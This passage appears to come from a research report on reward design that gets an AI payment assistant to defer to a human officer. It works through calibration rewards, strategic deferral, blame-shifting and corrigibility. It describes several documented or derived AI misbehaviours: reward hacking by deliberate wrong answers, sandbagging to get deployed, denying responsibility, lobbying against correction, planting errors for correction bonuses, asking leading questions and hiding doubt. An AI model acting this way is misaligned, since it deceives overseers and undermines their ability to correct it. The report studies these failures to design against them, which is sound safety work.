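| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.36 | 1.00 | q is below 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 1.00 | never |
| 2 | 1.39 | 2.71 | 1.00 | never |

With α = 1, honest attempts always have a higher expected score, but only by q², which is 0.0001 on a hard case where the assistant has a 1% chance of being right. An assistant that reports 0 scores 1 whether it is right or wrong, so it has no reason to improve. Che and colleagues therefore want α above 1. With α = 2, the advantage at q = 0.01 is 0.0101, about a hundred times larger, and a right decision earns more than a wrong one even when the report is 0. The best policy is the same for both values, but training should find it more easily with the larger one.

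### How the report covers every threshold

The version with α = 1 is closely related to the ternary reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewards of this kind are weighted averages of ternary rewards with different thresholds, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Reporting a confidence of 0.7 amounts to answering under every threshold below 0.7 and abstaining under every higher one. Because the assistant has trained on all of these thresholds, the company can choose one later.

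But the weights are uneven. For α = 1, a threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), so thresholds above 0.99 have only 0.01% of the total weight. This is a problem for a company that sets λ = 99 and therefore needs 99% confidence. If the assistant has a 98% chance of being right but reports 0.999, it loses less than 0.0004 in expected training reward. In use, the program lets the decision through, and the company loses, on average, the value of one correct decision. Raising α doesn't help, because α doesn't affect the penalty for a false report.

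Wu and colleagues devised a reward that weights all thresholds equally. It gives r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, so the same false report loses about 0.04, over a hundred times more. It also penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. This suits oversight because underconfidence wastes some of the officer's time, while overconfidence hides the assistant's errors from her. Tan and colleagues found that rewards with this asymmetry generally produced less overconfident models. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, this reward lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on a version of HotpotQA, but from 53% to 33% on the easiest third of DeepMath-103K, a set of hard maths problems.

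### Results with the combined reward

Che and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with α = 2 on the same mix of questions that had made it collapse under the ternary reward. Over three runs, coverage rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81, and accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69. The average squared gap between confidence and outcome fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and an average squared gap of 0.05.

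A probe, here a small linear function, read the model's confidence from its internal state after the question, rather than from a stated answer. The probe was the weak point for the 1.5B model, because at first it let through only 47% of a group of questions that the model got right more than 90% of the time. If the accuracy and the squared gap cover the same questions, a probe that gave 0.69 every time would have achieved a squared gap of 0.21. The smaller model therefore seems to have improved mostly by getting more answers right, and much less by learning which ones were right. Che and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Kumaran and colleagues that language models' stated confidence tracks their commitment to an answer more than its correctness.

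Damani and colleagues trained models to state their confidence as a number. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the combined reward with α = 1. The model reasons about the question, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong and then states its confidence. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

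The table compares RLCR with other ways of training the same 7B model. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. The ranking score is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training | Accuracy | Ranking score | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
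|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness, then Brier score on the analysis and confidence only | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated its calibration error on HotpotQA. The model trained only for correctness gave almost every answer a confidence above 0.9, so almost no answers would have gone to the overseer at a threshold of 0.75. The abstention reward did little to improve calibration. Damani and colleagues suggest that it teaches a model only whether its confidence is above one threshold.

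Good calibration is not enough for choosing which cases to defer. A model that was right 62% of the time and always reported 0.62 would have no calibration error, but its reports would be useless for picking out its mistakes. The third row of the table is close to this case, with a calibration error of 0.08 and a ranking score barely better than chance. RLCR's ranking score of 0.69 is better, but a wrong answer still gets higher confidence than a right one in roughly three out of ten comparisons. The officer would therefore receive many sound decisions and miss many bad ones.

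Confidence reports can also be inaccurate on unfamiliar cases. If the assistant overstates its chances by 0.21, RLCR's average error on the other datasets, an invoice reported at 0.75 has only a 54% chance of being right. Such an error could let the first invoices from a new country pass the threshold.

A separate classifier did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA. On maths problems, it had the same calibration error, 0.10, and a better ranking score, 0.78 against 0.67. The company could therefore train the assistant for accuracy and use a second model to estimate confidence, much as Davidov and colleagues did with a small network. However, the classifier in these tests was a 7B model, which takes a lot of compute to run.

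### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

Some proper scoring rules make deliberate errors pay even when the reward includes a bonus for being right. The logarithmic score adds ln r for a right answer and ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. With a correctness reward of 1, an honest assistant with a 30% chance of being right expects

0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 = −0.31,

while a deliberately wrong answer with a report of 0 scores 0. Giving up pays whenever q is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed correctness reward closes this gap for every q, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1.

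They tested this with a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and report a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic score, the model chose −1 on nearly every task and its accuracy was zero. Under the Brier version, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02.

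The same logarithmic reward did not cause this behaviour when Damani and colleagues trained the 7B model on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. Tan and colleagues did find it on realistic questions, and they call it confidence reward hacking. Late in training, the 3B Qwen model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Unlike the −1 in the toy task, "Unknown" was not an option the model had been given.

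The table covers the modified HotpotQA questions. The accuracy figures show how much the model lost, although they count every kind of wrong answer, not only "Unknown". Doubling the weight of the Brier term has the same effect as setting α = 0.5.

| Reward | All relevant sources present | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier (α = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
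| Correctness plus double Brier (α = 0.5) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With α = 0.5, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers when it had all the sources and more than half when both were missing. This fits the derivation, in which giving up earns a higher expected reward only when q is below 0.5. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss this kind of selective hacking if overall accuracy still rises during training. In the payment case, the assistant would stop trying on difficult invoices, and the officer would see only low-confidence cases that look plausible.

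The derivation does not predict when a model will learn to exploit the loophole. On DeepMath-103K, the rewards with the double Brier term and the logarithmic score both drove accuracy below 0.1%. On BigMath, another set of maths problems, the double Brier term did almost no harm, even on the hardest third, where the model was right only about 32% of the time. A developer who saw no hacking on one set of invoices could therefore still see it on the next. A reward that never makes giving up worthwhile is safer. Setting α = 1 was enough in these tests, so the argument for a larger value is mainly theoretical.

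The logarithmic score can also be made safe with a smaller weight and a minimum on the reported confidence. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum of about 0.5%, and accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only for correctness.

### Doubtful invoices and important ones

Like Chow's rule, a confidence threshold doesn't account for whether the officer would do better than the assistant. The program could use a separate threshold for each type of invoice, but the company would need to know the officer's accuracy on each type.

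The threshold also doesn't account for the importance of the decision. The officer would receive a €20 stationery bill reported at 0.7, while a €2 million transfer reported at 0.99 would go through without her. The company could raise the threshold for large payments because errors there are more costly. That would help with doubtful transfers, but a sufficiently confident assistant would still make the payments that she wanted to decide on herself, as it would under an accuracy reward.

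Reserved decisions therefore need a separate rule, which the program can apply before reading the confidence report. If every payment above €50,000 goes to the officer, nobody has to find the right oversight bonus, and these payments still reach her when her queue is long. The assistant's training reward is the same whether or not she sees an invoice, so it gives the assistant no reason to split a payment to stay under the limit.

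The design works best when a program can hold back a decision and the training data contain the right answer. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade. If a language model grades the answers and sometimes gives credit for vague ones, the incentive to report honestly weakens in proportion to how often it does so. An assistant that negotiates with suppliers or changes bank details over many steps would need a confidence report and a known right answer for each step where it might have to ask.

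The assistant learns to decide every invoice and estimate its chance of being right, while a separate program hands invoices to the officer. The company gets deferrals, but training gives the assistant no disposition to defer. If an upgrade later let the assistant make payments without going through that program, this reward would not have taught it to ask the officer first.

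## Stopping a system from handing over hard cases and blame

An assistant that learns deferral as an action can raise its score by passing difficult invoices to the officer, which an assistant that decides every invoice in training can't do. If the score ignores what happens after the handover, the assistant gains by passing on the invoices it would probably get wrong, even when the officer is more likely than it is to get them wrong. Ordinary training on a ternary reward can produce this behavior, called strategic deferral, without any intention to cheat.

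### A better score and worse decisions

Suppose each of 100 invoices has four possible outcomes: pay, refuse, hold, or pay in part. The assistant is right 95% of the time on the 70 easy invoices and 60% of the time on the 30 hard ones. The hard invoices involve technical contracts that the officer doesn't know well, so she is right on only 40% of them, which is still better than the 25% expected from guessing. With λ = 3, the assistant's expected reward is 4 × 0.95 − 3 = 0.8 for deciding an easy invoice and 4 × 0.6 − 3 = −0.6 for deciding a hard one, compared with 0 for deferring.

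| | Assistant decides all 100 | Assistant defers the 30 hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's reward | 38 | 56 |
| Accuracy on the invoices it keeps | 84.5% | 95% |
| Accuracy of all final decisions | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Reward if every final decision counted | 38 | 14 |

Deferring raises the assistant's reward by 18 and makes its record look much better. But the officer gets 12 of the hard invoices right, while the assistant would have got 18 right, so the company makes six more mistakes. A supplier of such systems could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy on the cases its product handles.

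With an officer who is right 40% of the time, handing over a hard invoice is worth 4 × 0.4 − 3 = −1.4 to the company. Chow's rule would be correct here if handing it over were worth 0. The reward therefore overvalues deferral by 1.4 on each hard invoice, and these are the invoices the assistant has most reason to hand over.

### Charging the assistant for the officer's errors

The obvious fix is to score the assistant on the final decision, whoever makes it. The assistant then loses 30 × 1.4 = 42 points if it defers the hard invoices, which leaves it with 14. Deciding everything still earns 38, so strategic deferral no longer gives it the higher score.

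But this is the objective of learning to defer, which rewards accuracy and gives no credit for deferring to oversight for its own sake. Whether a system is offloading a hard case or respecting the officer's authority, it can end up deferring to someone who will probably decide worse. A reward based on accuracy penalises both because it doesn't measure whether the officer wanted to make the decision, which is the difference between them.

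Counting only part of the officer's result toward the assistant's reward doesn't separate them either. At a half share, deferring a hard invoice in the example earns −0.7, so the assistant keeps it. But if the officer were right half the time, deferring would earn −0.5, and the assistant would pass her invoices that it handles better than she does. The half share also causes the opposite error. On an invoice where she is 90% accurate and the assistant 85%, deferring earns 0.3 and deciding earns 0.4, so the assistant keeps a case it should defer.

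### Exempting reserved decisions

A more promising approach is to penalize the assistant for wrong outcomes on all but reserved decisions. On reserved decisions, deferring earns 0 whatever the officer decides, and the assistant loses 2 points for deciding by itself. Suppose 10 of the 100 invoices are above the €50,000 limit, 7 of them easy and 3 hard, and the officer is right on 90% of easy invoices. The assistant passes her those 10 and keeps the other 90, on which it is more accurate than she is. Overall accuracy is then 83.55%. The company gets the oversight it wanted with about one extra mistake per 100 invoices, compared with six extra under strategic deferral.

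The assistant could raise its score by changing which payments fall above the limit and so count as reserved. It loses 0.6 points if it decides a hard invoice and nothing if the invoice is reserved, so it would gain by merging two hard invoices from the same supplier into one payment above the limit. An easy invoice earns it 0.8 points below the limit and 0 above it, so it would also gain by splitting large, easy payments. The program that applies the limit should use the original invoices, not the payments that the assistant prepares from them.

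The company can remove most of this incentive by having the assistant record its own decision on each reserved invoice before the officer decides. The officer's decision takes effect, but the assistant's reward depends on whether its recorded decision matches the known right answer. The assistant then loses 0.6 points on a hard invoice and earns 0.8 on an easy one, whether the invoice is above or below the limit. It can no longer improve its score by passing cases to the officer, and her mistakes don't count against it. A small penalty for acting without her is enough to make it defer on reserved decisions, however accurate it becomes.

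The recorded decision works only where someone can establish the right answer. The decision also has to stay hidden from the officer until she has made up her mind, or it may influence her. Except on reserved decisions, the assistant's reward should still depend on the final outcome, or it would have no reason to pass her the invoices she handles better.

### Handing over blame

An assistant that hands over hard cases passes on invoices it is likely to get wrong. One that is trying to avoid blame instead passes on those where a mistake would be traced to it and heavily penalized, even if a mistake is unlikely.

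Suppose the company deducts 30 extra points when an error by the assistant causes a public complaint, but nothing if the officer made the decision. When an error on an invoice would cause such a complaint, an assistant with a 97% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.97 − 0.03 × 33 = −0.02, so it defers. On an equally difficult invoice where nobody outside the company would notice an error, its expected score is 0.88, so it decides. Human raters could unintentionally create the same incentive if they mark the assistant down for visible errors but not for the officer's approval of a bad payment.

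*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reviews experiments in which people shifted responsibility by delegating and were strongly motivated by the chance to do so. In some of them, blame shifted even when the person given the task had no real power over the outcome.

Their own experiment tested whether delegating to a machine also shifts blame. Each of the 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another person's payment. For some, the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made errors as often as the people in the room. The person affected could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4, depending on whether the chooser had delegated and on the outcome.

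In the machine group, people with bad outcomes received an average of €0.85 if they had used their own work and €1.30 if they had delegated to the algorithm. Delegating to another person made almost no difference, with averages of €0.73 and €0.83. People with good outcomes received about the same reward whether or not they had delegated. The difference in the machine group is only just significant (p = 0.041), and a significant difference in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

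The participants didn't exploit this leniency. 56% of the machine group delegated, compared with 46% of the human group, a difference that could be due to chance. The best predictors of delegation were how many puzzles people thought they had got wrong and how much they disliked risk.

In this experiment the blame moves from a person to a machine, but the worry for oversight is that it will move from the machine to a person. In a team of people and machines, the human operator may take the blame for an accident that she had little power to prevent. Elish (2019) called such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The finance officer would be in this position if the assistant spent all afternoon on a suspicious invoice and asked her to confirm it four minutes before the payment run, since the log would show that she approved it.

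*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of ways AI agents fail their users, includes this kind of late handover, where control returns to the user after an important action has begun or finished. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, offer a test for whether a handover is fair. A duty that comes with someone's role should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support they have, and not conflict with their other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is a driver having to take over instantly from a self-driving car. A company could build this test into the reward by treating a deferral as valid only if the officer gets enough time and the relevant documents, and otherwise counting a bad outcome against the assistant.

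Neither the crumple zone nor the experiments on delegation show that an AI system wants to avoid blame. The participants had money at stake, while an assistant in training responds only to what is rewarded. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems can cause harm and have tasks but cannot bear legal or moral responsibility. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, add that nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. They cite work on organisations that benefit when nobody is answerable for an automated decision. An officer could therefore end up as the crumple zone because her employer or the system's supplier arranged it that way, without the assistant having any motive.

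### Evidence from language models

None of the experiments found from 2025 and 2026 tests whether a language model defers to avoid blame. Such a test would keep case difficulty fixed and vary who is held responsible for a mistake. Several experiments come close to testing parts of this question.

There is some evidence that models can feign inability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes a test in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The review also describes an earlier study that instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, so those wrong answers show obedience more than strategy. *In-Context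 Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also reports deliberate underperformance, which the models mostly acknowledged in their reasoning. None of these models could pass a question to a person, so the results show only that a model can hide an ability when its instructions make that useful.

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of responsibility as a stake. The researchers gave eight models criminal roles in a text simulation, then showed each model a log of its actions and asked whether it had produced three of them. In one version, the prompt added that responsibility would go to the user if the user had directed the plan, and that a plan the model had formed by itself would reflect the model's own judgement.

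That addition cut the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged all three actions from 87.5% to 34.8%. Six other models acknowledged all three actions in 88–100% of runs under every version of the prompt. The eighth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused to answer so often that Tang and colleagues did not test it with the responsibility claim.

The drop may reflect blame avoidance or, more simply, a reaction to any sign of accusation. Telling Sonnet that a user had carried out its plan in the real world, without mentioning responsibility, lowered acknowledgement by 54.5 points, slightly more than the responsibility claim did. The questions also came after the event, so they don't test whether a model would hand a decision to someone else beforehand.

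*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared how people and Llama-3.3-70B agents with assigned personas divided responsibility for joint decisions. The agents showed a smaller gap than people between the credit they claimed for good outcomes and the blame they accepted for bad ones, though their narrower use of the scale may partly explain this. The result gives no sign that the model was more self-serving than people, at least when it only had to report its share of responsibility.

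A system that steered responsibility toward its users might meet little resistance. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), some participants who were shown manipulative chatbot behaviour said that users should have been more careful. In a scenario about hidden reasoning, though, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and only 2 the user. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) also cites earlier research in which robots that admitted fault kept more of people's trust than robots that blamed something else. Training on user ratings might therefore discourage an assistant from openly blaming the officer, but it would do little to stop the assistant from quietly arranging for her name to be on the decision.

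### Corrections that the system brings about

A system rewarded for deferring can also create occasions to defer. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates this with an agent that runs a car factory. The agent builds ten cars per step and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, people press a button that changes its goal, and it then loses 2 points for each petrol car. The agent can also build one fewer car in a step and instead lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

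Holtman varied the reward for each electric car made after the press. At 1.5 points or less, the agent lobbied to delay the press. At 2 points it didn't lobby, because a step's production was worth 20 points both before and after the press, and lobbying would only have meant making one less car. At 2.5 points it lobbied for two steps and brought the press forward by one step, and at 3 points it lobbied from the start. Only one of the seven values tested gave the agent no reason to interfere. Similarly, only a narrow range of flat bonuses produces selective deferral.

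Holtman's solution is to have the agent calculate a balancing payment when people press the button:

payment = value expected if nobody had pressed − value expected after the press.

Suppose a payment assistant expects 100 points from its current instructions and 60 after a correction. Without compensation, it loses 40 points by being corrected, so it has a reason to resist. A flat reward of 50 for being corrected brings its total to 110, so it has a reason to provoke the correction. A reward of exactly 40 leaves it with 100 whether or not it is corrected. In the car factory, this compensation stopped all lobbying, however much influence the agent had.

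The balance covers only the correction itself. Holtman also let the agent press or disable the button, and varied how much doing so changed production in that step. The agent left the button alone when either action lowered production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard for the agent to press or disable, for example by having a remote centre send signed messages that renew the agent's permission to continue.

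The follow-up *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) lets people replace the agent's reward function instead of just pressing a button. Without a balancing term in its reward, the agent would gain by manipulating people into uploading a more generous function. The term stopped this lobbying in the original factory, but not always in a version where people might sabotage the petrol line if the agent ignored their update. The agent calculates the term by simulating a future in which it keeps pursuing its old goal after the update, and in that future people sabotage the line. This makes being updated look worse than a delay, so agents with moderate influence lobbied to delay the update.

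These simulations use a perfect planner that knows how its world works, so they show which policies a reward favours, not what a trained language model would learn. They also show that an indifferent agent can plan badly, because it plans as if no update will ever come. In one run, it stopped production to build petrol-car equipment just before the update made that equipment useless. Although an assistant that is indifferent to correction has no reason to provoke it, the assistant also lacks a reason to seek it, and Critch and Krueger consider seeking correction necessary for staying corrigible over time.

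A reward for each accepted correction can even make it worthwhile to plant errors. Suppose the officer checks every proposed payment, catches a share k of the wrong ones and never overturns a right one. If she corrects a payment, the assistant gets +1 for the right final decision and a bonus b for accepting her correction. A deliberate error then earns k(1 + b) − (1 − k)λ on average. This is more than the 1 point for a correct proposal when

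b > (1 + λ)(1 − k)/k.

With λ = 3 and an officer who catches 80% of errors, planting errors raises the assistant's expected reward if the bonus is above 1. That threshold falls to 0.21 if she catches 95%, and to 0.04 if she catches 99%. The more reliable the officer is, the safer it is for the assistant to make a mistake on purpose. In the previous section, the assistant reported zero confidence when it made deliberate errors, but here it doesn't need to report any doubt.

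Hudson's design avoids this by rewarding willingness to accept a correction, whether or not one arrives. Scoring the assistant's original proposal instead of the corrected payment would also help. The assistant would then lose 3 points for a planted error, and the bonus would have to exceed 4 points to make up for that, however good the officer was at catching mistakes.

### Leading and empty questions

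A bonus for asking creates similar incentives. If each question earns a bonus of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.1, five needless questions about an invoice add 1 point, as much as deciding it correctly. Giving the bonus at most once per original invoice would stop the assistant from repeating itself, but it could still ask one needless question about each. The next section discusses a related problem, coding agents that flood their users with questions.

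How an assistant words its questions depends on who is scored on the outcome. Suppose the assistant is scored on the officer's decision about a hard invoice and gets a net bonus of 0.2 for asking her. If it decides alone, it earns −0.6. If it sets out the facts neutrally, she is right 40% of the time and it earns −1.2. If it words the question so that she always follows its recommendation, she is right 60% of the time, as it would be alone, and it earns −0.4. The leading question earns the most and also produces better decisions on average than the neutral one. But the officer is no longer an independent check, and the log records the assistant's decision as hers.

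If the outcome doesn't affect the assistant's reward, the assistant has no reason to steer her decision or to help her make it. It can earn the bonus with an uninformative request such as "Please confirm payment 4471", without mentioning that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday.

Training on decisions that the officer made before she saw any recommendation would remove the reward for leading her, because the assistant's wording could no longer change her answer, but it would also remove the reward for learning which facts she needs. The company could add a separate check that each request includes the invoice, the reason for doubt and any recent changes to the supplier's details, but an assistant could pass it and still bury the important fact among a dozen trivial ones. These predictions follow from the arithmetic of the rewards, and no experiment found so far tests whether a language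 model trained with an oversight bonus learns to ask leading or empty questions.

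## Keeping uncertainty visible when deferring is penalised

An assistant that never asks questions is as hard to oversee as one that asks empty ones. Suppose it pays an invoice from a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday, without telling the officer about the change. The assistant may not have noticed anything unusual, or it may have noticed and paid anyway. It may also have presented a doubtful payment as routine because its training penalised showing doubt. The payment log looks the same in each case, so the officer needs other evidence to work out which one happened.

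| What happened | Evidence that would show it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant did not notice | Neither its reasoning nor its internal state distinguishes the invoices it gets wrong | Training it to spot gaps in the information |
| It noticed and did not act | Doubt appears in its reasoning or internal state, but it pays without asking | Rewarding useful questions, or lowering the ask cost |
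| It concealed its doubt | Its reports change with the reward for reporting, while the doubt stays the same | Rewarding disclosure separately from the decision |

Uncertainty is hidden only when the assistant registers a doubt that doesn't reach the officer, so an assistant that never registers a doubt isn't hiding uncertainty. Training can produce this concealment even if the assistant doesn't intend to deceive, because it makes confident reports more likely whenever they score better.

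### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary grading teaches language models to guess. Many benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. This is the ternary reward with λ = 0, so the threshold for answering is also 0. Abstention fell to zero in the *KARL* training run that used such a reward, which fits the argument. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) makes the same point about datasets that reward a confident guess more than admitting uncertainty.

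Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating in each question's instructions how confident the model must be to answer. If the instructions require 75% confidence, a wrong answer loses 3 points. But a model may respond only weakly to such an instruction, as Mohamadi and colleagues found when they stated the penalty in the prompt.

The company would make the same grading mistake if it scored the assistant on the share of invoices it handles correctly without help. Every deferral would then count as a failure, so even a decision with a 30% chance of being right would score better on average than asking a question.

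Open-ended questions often have no answer key, so developers train a reward model on people's preferences to score responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models score answers that express doubt, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers to reasoning and knowledge questions. A good reward model should rank direct right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. All five models instead tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy at picking it over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average.

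The scored answers were ready-made, so the results don't show how much doubt a model trained on these scores would hide. But the scores reward leaving out the hedge, whether or not the doubt is justified.

Fein and colleagues also found a partial fix. They averaged a reward model's internal activations on hedged answers, subtracted the average on direct answers, and removed the resulting direction before scoring. This reduced the bias in all five models, which then scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on those they had ranked wrongly. But the fix also raised the scores of hedged answers in general, so a model trained on the corrected scores might learn to hedge too much.

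### When it pays to hide doubt

A penalty for asking gives the assistant an incentive not to ask, but it could still report its doubt in some other way. Hiding the doubt earns more reward only if reporting it is also penalised.

The confidence reports described earlier avoid this problem because the assistant's training reward is the same whether or not the officer sees an invoice. Suppose the company instead sends the officer every invoice reported below 0.75 and deducts 0.25 from the assistant's training reward each time. Under the Brier score, an assistant with a 60% chance of being right loses only (0.75 − 0.6)² = 0.0225 on average by reporting 0.75 instead of 0.6, and it avoids the 0.25 deduction.

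Exaggerating raises the assistant's expected reward whenever its true chance of being right is below 0.75 by less than the square root of the penalty for asking. That square root is 0.5 here, so the assistant would report 0.75 on every doubtful invoice where its chance of being right is above 0.25. If the company cut the penalty to 0.01, exaggerating would still raise the expected reward for chances between 0.65 and 0.75. A smaller penalty narrows this range but never eliminates it, so the company has to keep the penalty out of the reward that shapes the report.

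### HiL-Bench

Testing whether a system asks for help when it should requires tasks that it can't finish alone. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such tasks. Half involve changing real software, and half involve writing an SQL database query. Annotators removed or obscured information in each task, leaving three to five gaps per task and 1,131 in total.

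About 42% of the gaps are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for countries in the Middle East, which different users would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California that names schools in the south. The annotators chose gaps that an agent could not close by searching or guessing. Many gaps become apparent only during the work. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the written request.

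The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. The overseer is a program that uses a language model to compare each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the missing information, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve, so an agent that stays silent does so despite having permission to ask.

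The main measure, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that target a gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asks no questions also scores badly.

The table gives the main results. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

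| Model and task type | Passed with full information | Passed when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
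| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Some models are better at asking than their pass rates suggest, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If Claude had an independent 61.2% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would do so at least once on 36% of tasks. Its actual pass rate on SQL was 39.3%, so missed gaps could account for most of its failures there, even though it resolved more than half of the gaps.

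The models also fail in opposite ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per SQL task, although the average task has four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6, and more than four of those were irrelevant. An assistant like GPT-5.3-Codex would ask a finance officer too few questions, while one like Gemini would waste much of her time.

### Why the agents stayed silent

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. On SQL tasks, 76–88% of the GPT models' reasoning failures came from wrong beliefs, and access to ask_human barely changed this. These agents mostly seem not to have noticed the gaps. But the classification relies on what the agents wrote and did, so it can't rule out doubt that existed only in their internal states.

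Claude more often recognised the problem. In 45% of its alignment failures, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information, it recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. This figure comes from only 20 failures, all on SQL tasks where the ask_human tool was unavailable. With the tool available, Claude did the same in 8 of 20 failures, which is better evidence that it noticed a problem and didn't defer, because it could have asked.

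The other models did almost as well with the tool. The classifier found explicit evidence of a bad result before submission in 12 of 34 alignment failures for GPT-5.3-Codex, 11 of 35 for Gemini and 6 of 21 for GPT-5.4. Claude differed mainly in saying outright that a task was infeasible. None of these figures shows concealment, because the benchmark doesn't vary the reward for admitting doubt.

Newer models do much better. In the paper's full ranking, which covers both kinds of task, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27% and GPT-5.5 passed 29%, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads the latest Scale Labs ranking with 79.7%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3%. That ranking doesn't name its measure, but the figures in an earlier edition match the paper's pass rates. If the measure is unchanged, models have since largely overcome the limit shown by the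 low scores in the table. The ranking doesn't give precision, so the newer models may be better at spotting gaps or may simply ask more questions.

### Paying for useful questions

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask questions. The model received +0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found, from 0 to 1. The rewards didn't depend on whether it then solved the task.

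Taking the payments for questions alone, a question with probability p of being useful is worth asking when

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is above 25%. The final payment lowers this threshold. In a task with four gaps, finding another one adds 0.25, so a useful question earns 0.55 in total and asking pays when p is above about 15%. The model can gain by asking even if five questions out of six are useless.

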